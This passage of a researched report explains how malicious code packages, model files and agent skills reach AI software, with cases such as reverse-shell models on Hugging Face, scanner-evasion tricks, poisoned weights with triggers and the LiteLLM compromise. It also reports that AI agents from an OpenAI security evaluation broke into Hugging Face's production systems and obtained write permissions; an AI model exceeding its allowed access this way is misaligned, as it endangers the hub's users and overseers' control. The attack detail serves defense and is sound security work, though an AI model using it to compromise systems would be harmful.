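# Malicious dependencies in AI software supply chains and how they are reported

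## What is a malicious dependency of an AI system?

A dependency of an AI system is any outside component that the system loads or runs, such as a code package, a model file or a set of instructions for an AI agent. A dependency is malicious if someone deliberately made or altered it to harm those who use it. AI developers use many dependencies because few can afford to train a large model from scratch, and even fewer want to write their own numerical software. They download both, usually for free, from public services that almost anyone can upload to. If a downloaded component contains code, that code generally runs with the same access to files, passwords and networks as the developer's own program.

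### One application and its parts

In an invented example, a small web service sorts customers' comments into positive, neutral and negative, and an AI agent drafts replies to the negative ones. The developer's own code, perhaps a hundred lines, imports Transformers, a Python package from the company Hugging Face for loading and running models. Transformers is a direct dependency because the developer chose it and wrote its name in a list of requirements. It requires other packages, including NumPy for arithmetic and Tokenizers for cutting text into pieces, which the installer fetches automatically. These are transitive dependencies, meaning that another dependency brought them in, and the developer may never learn their names.

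Attackers have used that second route for years. According to Black Duck, a malicious package appeared in 2018 on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, and became a dependency of the popular package event-stream. The malicious package was downloaded more than 8 million times in under three months. AI software gives attackers many places to do the same. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) studied a reference set of 48 open-source projects that production AI systems use, and found that they declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages.

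The next dependency is the model. One line of the program gives its name, and Transformers downloads the files when the program first needs them. Suppose the developer picks a multilingual sentiment classifier by a user called lxyuan, the running example in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). It has more than 655,000 downloads, and other people have fine-tuned it (trained it further) into 24 new models. Only four of those had moved to safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers and no program code. The other 20 kept the parent's older format, so a developer who chose one of them would inherit that format too. Some model repositories also contain Python code, which Transformers will run if the developer switches on the `trust_remote_code` option.

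A model's configuration files, which record how it is put together, can also be unsafe, although they look inert. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified three Python libraries, including NVIDIA's NeMo, that use a tool called Hydra to read a model's settings in a way that allows the settings to run code. A developer who wants a NeMo model would therefore also get Hydra, through NeMo, without choosing it.

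The agent that drafts the replies also loads its own components. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. A tool server is a separate program that the agent calls for a task such as looking up an order. According to research surveyed in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), attackers can hide malicious behavior in a skill's instructions or companion scripts and make that behavior depend on the context in which the agent uses the skill. A skill's scripts may also install packages, so skills can have transitive dependencies.

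Developers get all these parts through publishing systems. A package registry is a public service that distributes code packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model hub hosts model files and their repositories. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. Each release of a package has a version number, and a program can specify an exact version or accept the newest. On Hugging Face, a commit hash serves the same purpose by identifying the state of a repository at one moment. Hugging Face advises developers to specify a particular hash, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that nothing enforces this.

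Publishing credentials are passwords or tokens that let the holder upload a new version under a project's name. A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test the code, assemble a release and often upload it, so it tends to hold these credentials. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the pipeline of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to publish a backdoored release.

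### Malicious, vulnerable, compromised, poisoned

People use "vulnerable" and "malicious" loosely, but the difference determines what a user should do. A vulnerable component has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A malicious component is designed to do harm, as SiliconANGLE (2023) put it when reporting on a new database of such packages. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes an ordinary flaw in PyTorch, a library that developers use to build and run many AI models. A specially crafted model file could corrupt memory, and perhaps run code, even when the developer had turned on PyTorch's restricted loading mode. PyTorch was the vulnerable dependency, and a file built to exploit the flaw would be the malicious one.

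A vulnerable model is one whose format or code an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has put an attack in it. Any model stored in pickle, Python's object-storage format, is vulnerable because a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. The danger depends partly on how the user loads the file, and is smaller if the program restricts what the loader may do.

A compromised release is a malicious version of a legitimate project, published by someone who gained the project's publishing rights. Typosquatting also produces malicious dependencies, but the attacker publishes under a name that resembles a trusted one and waits for people to use it by mistake. Checking the spelling of a package's name may catch a typosquat, but it can't catch a compromised release, whose name is correct.

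The harm in a poisoned model lies in its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, or in the text that accompanies them, rather than in malicious program code. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. An attacker can slip poisoned examples into data that a developer later trains on, so that the developer unknowingly makes the poisoned model. Or the attacker can act as a model provider and release weights in which a trigger, such as a particular phrase, already leads to a harmful action. A poisoned model is still a malicious dependency if someone altered it in order to harm its users. It is harder to inspect than other malicious dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people can read a script to work out its behaviour but cannot do so with weights. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this harm either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026)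 explains that the format and the usual scanners deal with code that runs on loading, whereas a poisoned model does its harm later, in use.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts 22 supply-chain threats along roughly these lines. One group covers weaknesses in file formats, another covers tampering with a model's data or weights, and a third covers malicious packages, typosquatting and pipeline compromises. A single file can fall into more than one group, as when a pickle model contains both poisoned weights and a program that steals credentials.

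### OpenSSF's definition

For code packages there is a published test. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a public collection of reports on malicious packages, which Brown and Kadouri (2023), in *Introducing OpenSSF's Malicious Packages Repository*, announced as the first open-source system to gather such reports across registries. To count as malicious under the definition from OpenSSF (2023), a package must meet three conditions:

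1. It is publicly available in a package registry.
2. Installing or using it would call for some sort of incident response, because of a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity; or it sends out an identifier that an attacker could use directly against the victim, such as a username for phishing or password guessing.
3. It violates the registry's terms, or people would reasonably consider that the registry has to remove it.

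"Incident response" can require a lot of work. The collection stores its reports as OSV records, which are advisories in the machine-readable Open Source Vulnerability format. OSV's *MAL-2026-6582* (2026), a typical example, tells users to treat any computer with the package on it as fully compromised and to replace every secret and key from a different computer. It also warns that removing the package may leave other malicious software behind.

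The three conditions concern what a package does and whether it belongs in a registry, and they do not include intent. DevGuard's *OSSF Malicious Packages* describes the collection as focusing on intentional malice rather than accidental weaknesses, which is fair for most of its contents. OpenSSF keeps out accidental weaknesses through its scope rules, which exclude vulnerability reports. It also does not count telemetry (usage data that a package sends to its makers) or obfuscated code as malicious on its own. A hacking tool qualifies only if it runs a malicious payload (the part that does the harm) during installation.

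The definition covers packages in registries. Applying it to a model on a hub or to an agent skill requires some analogy, but its central test, whether using the model or skill would call for incident response, still works well enough.

### Three hard cases

**A researcher's harmless demonstration.** Security researchers often upload files that prove an attack would work without doing damage. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a tool that runs a model and reports it as malicious only when it detects a harmful action. They tested it on 84 files that an earlier research dataset had labelled malicious, and 16 of them only printed text. If malice requires an aim to harm, those 16 are only demonstrations. OpenSSF similarly treats a package that only prints a message as a nuisance.

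The two approaches classify the demonstration differently once it does slightly more. Brown and Wheeler, writing about OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, found that the malicious packages it detected usually ran a simple script on installation and sent back a few details about the machine. They thought most came from researchers seeking bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, because most of the packages took little beyond a machine name or a username and were not disguised. Taking a username can be enough to meet OpenSSF's second condition, and OpenSSF's scope rules expressly include researchers' activity. Even an empty package counts if it relies on dependency confusion, in which an outsider publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one so that the company's installer fetches the outsider's package instead.

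This strictness makes sense for the owner of the machine, who cannot know who wrote the script. As Brown and Wheeler point out, any of those packages could have done far more harm. But the strictness is a problem for anyone counting attacks. Ali and Case confirmed 41 malicious models in their main scan of Hugging Face, yet at least 31 of the repositories have "poc" (proof of concept) or "bypass" in their names, and they describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

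The invented web service uses a popular sentiment classifier that has a real warning in Protect AI's scanning database, for code execution through its file format, pickle. The database has two grades of warning. The weaker, described in Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-101*, applies to a pickle model with a suspicious operator that the scanner has not conclusively found to be malicious. The stronger, which the classifier has, reports arbitrary code execution "detected" on loading. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* page, which shows results for a test repository, labels the weaker kind of finding "Suspicious" and the stronger kind "Unsafe".

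That still does not show an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe*, the entry for an image-recognition model, gives the same stronger warning with a one-line description and the label "Unsafe", but identifies no stolen data, attacker or server. Scanners of this type also make mistakes. In Ali and Case's tests, Protect AI's open-source tool ModelScan raised 16 false alarms because it treats `getattr`, a routine Python function, as dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues call the classifier an artifact that the scanner confirmed as malicious, but they describe no payload in it. They also caution that automatic labels may be unreliable and that their findings do not establish exploitation.

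On that evidence, "vulnerable model" is the right term for the classifier. If someone opened the file and found instructions for stealing passwords, the classifier should be called a malicious dependency instead, though the scanner's label might stay the same.

A legitimate project can have one malicious version. Cloudsmith's *Risk detection* gives a made-up example in which a thief takes over the `super-utils` maintainer's account and publishes version 1.2.4 with code that steals credit-card details. Version 1.2.4 is a compromised release and clearly malicious. The earlier versions are unaffected, and the project is sound again once the maintainer has the account back, so it would be wrong to call `super-utils` malicious without giving a version. The people at risk are those who installed 1.2.4 during its exposure window, the time when it was available to download.

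OpenSSF counts account takeovers as in scope and has a procedure for marking particular versions of a package as false positives when others are malicious. The procedure matters because a record can easily cover too many versions. One entry in the OSV record mentioned above lists version 1.3.2 and also gives a range that starts at 0 and has no end, which in that format includes every version. This is harmless for a package that was malicious from the start, but for a hijacked project it would flag years of legitimate releases as malicious.

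A package's own maintainer can also publish a harmful version. The maintainer of the JavaScript package `node-ipc` added code that deleted files on machines with certain network addresses, as a protest. OpenSSF's rules allow such a version to be called malicious because it destroys data, but it was not a compromised release because nobody had seized the project's publishing rights.

The same problem is harder to solve for models, because many have no version numbers. If an attacker replaces the weights in a well-known repository for two days, users need more than the repository's name to know whether the copy they downloaded last month is safe, so a warning has to identify the commit or the file itself.

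## How do model repositories deliver malicious code, and what has been found there?

A model repository is a folder of files, and more than one of them can make a computer run code. The weights file may contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file. The folder may also hold scripts, with instructions on the model's page for running them, or Python code that the loading library downloads with the weights. In some formats, the model's calculations can include steps that read files or use the network.

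### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle can save and restore a list of numbers, but it has no built-in way to rebuild every kind of Python object. Each kind can therefore supply the name of a function that rebuilds it and the arguments to call that function with. PyTorch relies on this for model weights. Its files name a function that rebuilds a block of numbers, and the loader calls that function for each block.

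Whoever writes the file chooses the function. Suppose someone makes a pickle file whose recipe names `print`, Python's function for putting text on the screen, and gives it the word "hello". The loader reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results in a pile called a stack:

1. The first instruction names `print`. The loader looks the function up and puts it on the stack.
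2. The next instructions supply the word "hello". The loader puts it on the stack as the function's argument.
3. An instruction called REDUCE follows. The loader takes the function and the argument off the stack and calls one with the other, and "hello" appears on the screen.
4. The loader puts the function's result on the stack. `print` returns nothing useful, so this is an empty value.
5. The STOP instruction ends the file, and the loader hands the empty value to the program as the object it asked for.

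Pickle normally rebuilds objects by calling functions named in the file. An attacker can name a function that starts a command shell, and the loader will call it. If the file also contains a complete working model, the user may notice nothing.

The loader starts running the instructions in a model file without first checking the whole file. ReversingLabs, a security company, showed this with a harmless file that wrote a line of text to disk. Its researchers inserted a faulty instruction just before the end and loaded the file. Python reported an error, but the text was already on the disk. A malicious model may therefore run its payload even if it fails to load.

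In a few of the files that Ali and Case examined, loading the file only returned a function, and the harmful code ran later, when the program called that function. A different file extension doesn't make a file safe, because other formats can also contain pickle data. Joblib files, which often hold models from the scikit-learn library, contain it, and so do some NumPy files.

### Code outside the weights file

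The simplest alternative to a malicious weights file is a malicious loader script. The attacker uses the model's page to tell users to download the model's folder and run the script, supposedly to set up the model. The script runs with the user's permissions, and the attack works with any weights format.

Some repositories include Python code alongside the weights because a new kind of model may need calculations that Transformers doesn't yet support. Switching on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default according to Hive Security, lets Transformers run that code, so the developer has to trust whoever wrote it. Unless the developer specifies a commit, they are also trusting any code uploaded later.

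A third route is the model's graph, the stored list of calculation steps and the connections between them. Keras, a library for building neural networks on top of TensorFlow, has a Lambda layer that lets a model's maker add a Python function as one of the steps. Keras models were the second most common type on Hugging Face when the software company JFrog examined the hub in 2024. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* explains that Transformers loads only the weights of TensorFlow models, which excludes any Lambda layer. A developer who loads the same model directly through Keras also loads the function.

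An attack through TensorFlow's SavedModel format needs no Python function. Some of TensorFlow's standard operations read and write files or send data to another machine, and an attacker can put these into the model's graph alongside ordinary arithmetic. Ali and Case ran four such attacks that other researchers had published in 2025. One read a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers, and sent it to another machine while the model was making a prediction. They argue that blocking the operations is impractical because harmless models depend on them. But all 41 malicious models in their main scan used pickle or a related format instead. On that evidence, attackers have had little reason to use graph attacks, even though they work.

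A model can also load another model. JFrog points to a flaw in Transformers, recorded in 2023, that let an innocent-looking model cause malicious code from a second model to run. The second model would be a transitive dependency.

### What safetensors and restricted loading prevent

A safetensors file begins with a table that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function, so the "hello" file has no equivalent in safetensors.

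That protection covers only the file itself. The same repository can still contain a loader script, custom Python code or a settings file that another library reads unsafely. It may also hold a second copy of the weights in pickle format, which an older program might load instead. An attacker can also poison the weights themselves.

Attackers could also exploit the conversion of old models. Hugging Face offers a bot that converts pickle weights to safetensors and proposes the new file to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a research demonstration in which HiddenLayer, another security company, built a malicious PyTorch model that allowed it to impersonate this bot. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to any repository that trusted the bot and replaced its owner's models. Whether a safetensors file can be trusted therefore depends on the account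 or service that produced it.

Restricted loading keeps pickle but lets the loader call only a short list of permitted functions. PyTorch's version, an option called `weights_only`, would stop the "hello" file at step 1 because rebuilding weights doesn't require `print`. The option has been on by default since version 2.6.

The list is hard to write. If it is too short, legitimate models fail to load, and a developer in a hurry may turn the restriction off. A research tool called PickleBall tries to solve this by analysing a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. In tests that Ali and Case report, PickleBall blocked all 84 files labelled malicious but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones. The restricted loader can also have flaws, such as the PyTorch vulnerability described earlier. PyTorch's option also does not protect a program that opens a Joblib file with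 Joblib.

The developer of the comment-sorting service would be sensible to look for a safetensors version of the classifier first, and to use restricted loading if there is none. Neither step protects against malicious code in the repository's scripts if the developer runs them.

### JFrog's finds in 2024

JFrog scanned new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day and reported about 100 models with real, harmful payloads. Its fullest description is of `baller423/goober2`, a PyTorch model that opened a reverse shell when a program loaded it. In a reverse shell, the victim's computer connects to the attacker's server and runs the commands the attacker types there. The payload had separate code for Windows and for other systems. The model was gone from Hugging Face by the time JFrog published its findings.

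It is unclear whether the uploader was a criminal. The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network. JFrog soon found the same payload with a different address in `star23/baller13`, whose page told people not to download it, a warning a criminal would have little reason to post. But researchers usually demonstrate an attack with something harmless, such as opening the calculator, while these files tried to give a real server control of the machine. JFrog considers that a breach of a basic principle of security research, whoever did it.

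JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake secrets and the tools a data scientist would normally have, and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but no commands arrived. This is consistent with either a researcher who only wanted proof that the payload worked or an attacker who recognized the decoy.

Several users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog takes the reports as a sign that these users had fallen victim to the model. That goes further than the evidence, since they could have found the payload by inspecting the file without loading it.

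### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells, one of them `glockr1/ballr7`. It used the name nullifAI for the technique that had kept Hugging Face's scanner from marking them as unsafe. The payload was at the start of each pickle file, and the file broke off soon afterwards. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used, stopped with an error on damaged files like these and didn't report the dangerous function it had already passed.

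ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had been there for more than eight months. The article also notes that "ballr7" resembles the names JFrog had found, which may point to the same person.

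ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept because they didn't imitate anything popular. Their packaging supports this, since the uploader had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open. Anyone who tried to load one the usual way would have got an error before the payload ran. Neither account names a victim.

### LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model

On 30 March 2026 Hala Ali, one of the two researchers behind the runtime scanner discussed earlier, found a repository presented as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ali (2026) explains in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that the configuration file described a model with 24 layers, which would need roughly 300 MB of weights. But the weights file was 10.2 KB and contained only a pickle payload that opened a reverse shell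 to a rented Amazon server in Singapore.

One repository on Hugging Face had been online for three days and showed 108 downloads. No scanner had raised a warning, but only some had returned "No issue", and the others were still "Queued". The uploader had packed the file in an old PyTorch layout that PyTorch could read but the scanners couldn't. Researchers had already described this weakness, and Ali and Case believe this was the first documented time it was exploited outside a laboratory.

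Ali reported the model to Hugging Face and to Amazon. Hugging Face removed it within two days, and Amazon took action against the server.

Her advisory classifies the model as malicious, and its effects were malicious, but nobody has published the uploader's identity. The account was called NoSpaceAvailable and the organization LQCTestingSpace. The history shows 12 commits in two sessions, the last five within 11 minutes. Ali reads this as an attacker refining the payload, but a researcher testing whether the old layout still got past the scanners would leave much the same history. The false Qwen2 configuration is also ambiguous. It disguised the file, but Ali notes that it also made the file loadable through Transformers, which a tester would have needed too. The live server makes an innocent explanation less likely, as it did in JFrog's cases.

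No victim has been confirmed. A download doesn't show that anyone loaded the file, and automated scanners also download models. The published trace of the researchers' own test ends with an attempt to connect and two error messages, so it doesn't show anyone taking control of the machine. Ali and Case ran their PyTorch tests on version 2.4.0 and an older one, both from before restricted loading became the default, so their result doesn't show what would have happened on an up-to-date computer.

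A user could have detected this case without a scanner, because the weights file was about 30,000 times too small for the model it was supposed to contain.

### cgruzicka/test-lora-weights

Ali's second case, from the same scanning project, was a repository that appeared to hold LoRA weights, a small add-on that adjusts a larger model. Ali (2026) reports in *Malicious ML Model Report* that when she loaded the repository's two files in a controlled environment, the payload started a shell and ran commands to get the username, machine name and system version. It read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine, and collected environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. It then made encrypted connections to four outside addresses.

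It is less certain what data, if any, the payload sent. The advisory lists "possible data exfiltration", while the later paper by Ali and Case states that the payload exfiltrated the data it collected. The payload gathered information and then connected to outside servers, so theft is the natural reading, but the advisory's wording is safer for anyone relying only on these two accounts.

This time, Hugging Face's scanning had already flagged the repository as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026, but anyone could still download it. She recommended removing it, but Ali and Case list it as still online in September 2026. Hugging Face has warned about dangerous files without blocking them since at least JFrog's investigation. This leaves the decision to users, who may not see the warning if, for instance, a program downloads the model for them.

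The repository's name suggests a test. Ali acknowledged this but judged the behaviour consistent with malicious activity. A test could still be malicious, because the payload would collect access keys from strangers' machines. The uploader's purpose remains unknown, and neither account names a victim. The counter showed no downloads when Ali and Case recorded it, but the count must have been incomplete, because they had to download the files to run them.

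### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

Two days after that report, HiddenLayer found a repository with a much clearer purpose. In April 2026 OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an impostor had copied its description word for word and reached Hugging Face's list of trending projects. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copied page differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

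The `loader.py` script first showed fake training output, similar to what a real loader might show. It then called a function whose name suggested a check for damaged files, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository, and someone who inspected the repository would not have found the final malware there.

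The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights on Windows and set Microsoft Defender to ignore the file it was about to install. That file was an infostealer, a program that finds valuable data on a computer and sends it to a thief. It collected saved passwords and cookies from browsers, Discord login data, cryptocurrency wallets and settings from file-transfer programs, and it took screenshots. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. On Linux and macOS the script failed silently and did no damage.

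HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password from a different computer. The malware started through a scheduled task that deleted itself after about two seconds, so not finding the task doesn't mean a computer is clean.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and reached first place on the trending list. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Its evidence is strongest for the likes: 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. It gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but hundreds of thousands of real people were unlikely to have found a brand-new copy in less than a day. The numbers mattered because a high trending rank would have made real users more likely to see the repository.

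Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. No published account names a victim. The people at risk were Windows users who followed the instructions, and neither counter shows how many did.

Nobody has suggested that this was research. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April under the account `anthfu`, with nearly the same loader and the same address for fetching commands. Most were named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the servers had also distributed different malware connected to a typosquatted npm package. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked", and shared servers don't prove much more than that. If they are linked, the same criminals were publishing malware on both a model hub and a package registry.

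A developer who accepted only safetensors files would have had no protection here. The attack didn't need anyone to load a model at all.

Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August 2026 and describe two more examples of real malware. One, `antarge/minilm-finetuned`, imitated a small language model called MiniLM and started command shells when loaded. They found it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. That is a lot for an unknown account, and it suggests that many downloads of new models come from automated programs. The other, `afdafdfsd/aaaadsdf`, posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. Ali and Case found it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled it when they reported it.

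### Abandoned account names

All of these uploaders used new names, which a careful developer might have noticed. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that an attacker could sometimes take over a name that developers already trusted.

Programs request Hugging Face models by author and model name, in the form `Author/ModelName`. When an author deleted their account, anyone could register that author's name. An attacker could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and every program that still requested the original would receive the replacement.

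Whether users would notice the replacement depends on what happened to the original model. If it was deleted with the account, their programs would have failed until the attacker registered the old name, and the failures might have prompted someone to investigate. If the author had transferred the model to a new owner before the account was deleted, Hugging Face would have redirected requests for the old name to the new one. Once the attacker registered the old name, the redirect would have stopped and users' programs would have loaded the malicious model without any interruption.

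Unit 42 tested two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, it found models that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it. This gave them access to the container running the model, but only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. A similar test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them the permissions of the machine that served the model. They removed the payload after both tests.

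Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models every day since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it stops customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still described the underlying issue as a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone.

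Unit 42 documents no case of a criminal doing this. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on working services, so the risk is real, but their demonstration doesn't show how often others have tried it.

Their main advice is to specify an exact commit. If the attacker's new repository doesn't contain that commit, the program should fail instead of loading the wrong model. For important systems, they recommend keeping a checked copy of the model in storage the developer controls.

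### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who took over an author's abandoned name would affect only that author's models, while one who controlled the hub itself could in principle alter any model on it. This risk became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

The attackers got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's own processing, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A loader ran code supplied with a dataset, and a configuration file could also cause code to run. Hugging Face faced the same risk as a developer who switches on `trust_remote_code`, but on servers that held credentials for much of its infrastructure. It has since closed both routes.

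According to the 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean, but for public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the hub), it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. A later passage, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, is firmer. It says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the evaluation's challenges, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

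*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's 27 July technical timeline, reports that the agents reached a small number of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit, container image or package that had shipped as a result. Dubach rightly distinguishes this finding from a claim that the agents never had write access.

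The published evidence therefore gives no reason to think that anyone altered a hosted model. That evidence comes from Hugging Face itself, which worked with outside forensic specialists, and users can't inspect the logs behind it. The agents entered the production systems on 11 July, so developers who recorded the hash of one of their model files before then can check the file by downloading the same commit again and comparing the hashes.

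## What happened when packages used by AI systems were compromised?

Most of the people who uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face had to get strangers to choose a new repository. An attacker who takes over an established package doesn't have to do this, because developers already use the package and many of their installers fetch the newest version automatically. Attackers took over LiteLLM, a Python package found in many AI applications, twice in 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts the first attack with most malware on the registry, which arrives as new packages that people install by mistake or on someone's recommendation.

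### Why attackers wanted LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to language models from many companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in one format, which can save developers from writing separate code for each. An organization can also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that forwards model requests from all the organization's programs to the right company. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million LiteLLM downloads a month.

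Each forwarded request normally needs an API key, a secret the model company uses to identify which customer to bill. A LiteLLM proxy may hold the keys for a whole organization, and the same machine often also has passwords for databases and cloud services. If the hypothetical comment-sorting service used LiteLLM to draft its replies, a malicious version of LiteLLM could read any secret the service could.

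Some users never chose LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and tool servers could have installed it as a transitive dependency.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing rights

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities and that many developers run in their build pipelines. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a badly configured automated job in Trivy's GitHub project. The group used the token three weeks later, on 19 March 2026. Aqua replaced some of its credentials, but the clean-up was incomplete.

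TeamPCP then used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A tag is a label that a project can move from one commit to another. If developers had specified one of the changed tags, their next build would have fetched the attackers' code, even though they may have thought the tag kept them on the same version.

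LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it could pick up the malicious one. All the pipeline's jobs shared an environment, so the malicious Trivy could take secrets intended for the publishing job. These included long-lived credentials for uploading to PyPI, which a scanner doesn't need.

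These credentials let the attackers upload to PyPI directly, without changing LiteLLM's source code or going through its normal release process. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. Reading LiteLLM's public source code that morning would not have revealed the malware.

LiteLLM first described the Trivy connection as something it believed, while PyPI's report of 2 April treats it as established.

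### Code that runs on import, and code that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that this code ran when a program imported (loaded) the proxy module. A program that used only other parts of LiteLLM might therefore have had 1.82.7 installed without running the malicious code.

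Version 1.82.8 removed that limit by adding a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads the `.pth` files in its package folder every time it starts. These files normally list additional places for Python to look for packages, but Python also runs some lines in them as code. Once 1.82.8 was installed on a computer, even a Python script unrelated to LiteLLM, such as one for resizing photographs, could start the payload.

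The payload searched for passwords, API keys, SSH keys and cloud credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. It also installed a backdoor that could fetch more programs. If the computer belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together), the payload tried to spread to the other machines.

PyPI describes the malware as running on installation. HiddenLayer's account is more precise, but the difference shouldn't reassure anyone who installed either version. Datadog Security Labs (2026) advises them to treat every credential on the machine as exposed and to look for signs of the backdoor.

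### Discovery by accident

The new startup file also exposed the attack. It launched the payload in a second Python process, which read the same file when it started and launched another. The processes kept multiplying until the computer crashed. The computer belonged to someone at the AI company FutureSearch, and the crash happened inside Cursor, a code editor. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) calls this an accidental "fork bomb".

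Callum McMahon of FutureSearch investigated the LiteLLM attack with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Willison (2026) quotes part of their exchange in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. McMahon and Claude downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM 1.82.8 into an isolated container and found the malicious file in it, which ruled out something else on McMahon's computer as the source. Claude also suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI.

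People had meanwhile begun discussing the attack in a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page. The attackers flooded the issue with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned", a label for requests that a project has decided not to act on. Users could therefore no longer rely on LiteLLM's own page for accurate information. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported the interference and warned that the accounts of LiteLLM's author were probably compromised.

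PyPI was a separate organization with its own reporting system, so the attackers couldn't close the reports there. PyPI received 13 reports and quarantined the package, which stopped people from installing it while the administrators investigated. The table combines times from Integrity360, FutureSearch, LiteLLM and PyPI. The two approximate times come from adding PyPI's published intervals to the time of the first upload.

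| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is also malicious |
| 12:44 | Attackers start disrupting the GitHub issue |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
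| By 20:15 | PyPI has lifted the quarantine |

PyPI says the total exposure window was 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes can't be right if the other times are correct, because it would mean PyPI quarantined the package before FutureSearch found the malware.

### Who was affected in March?

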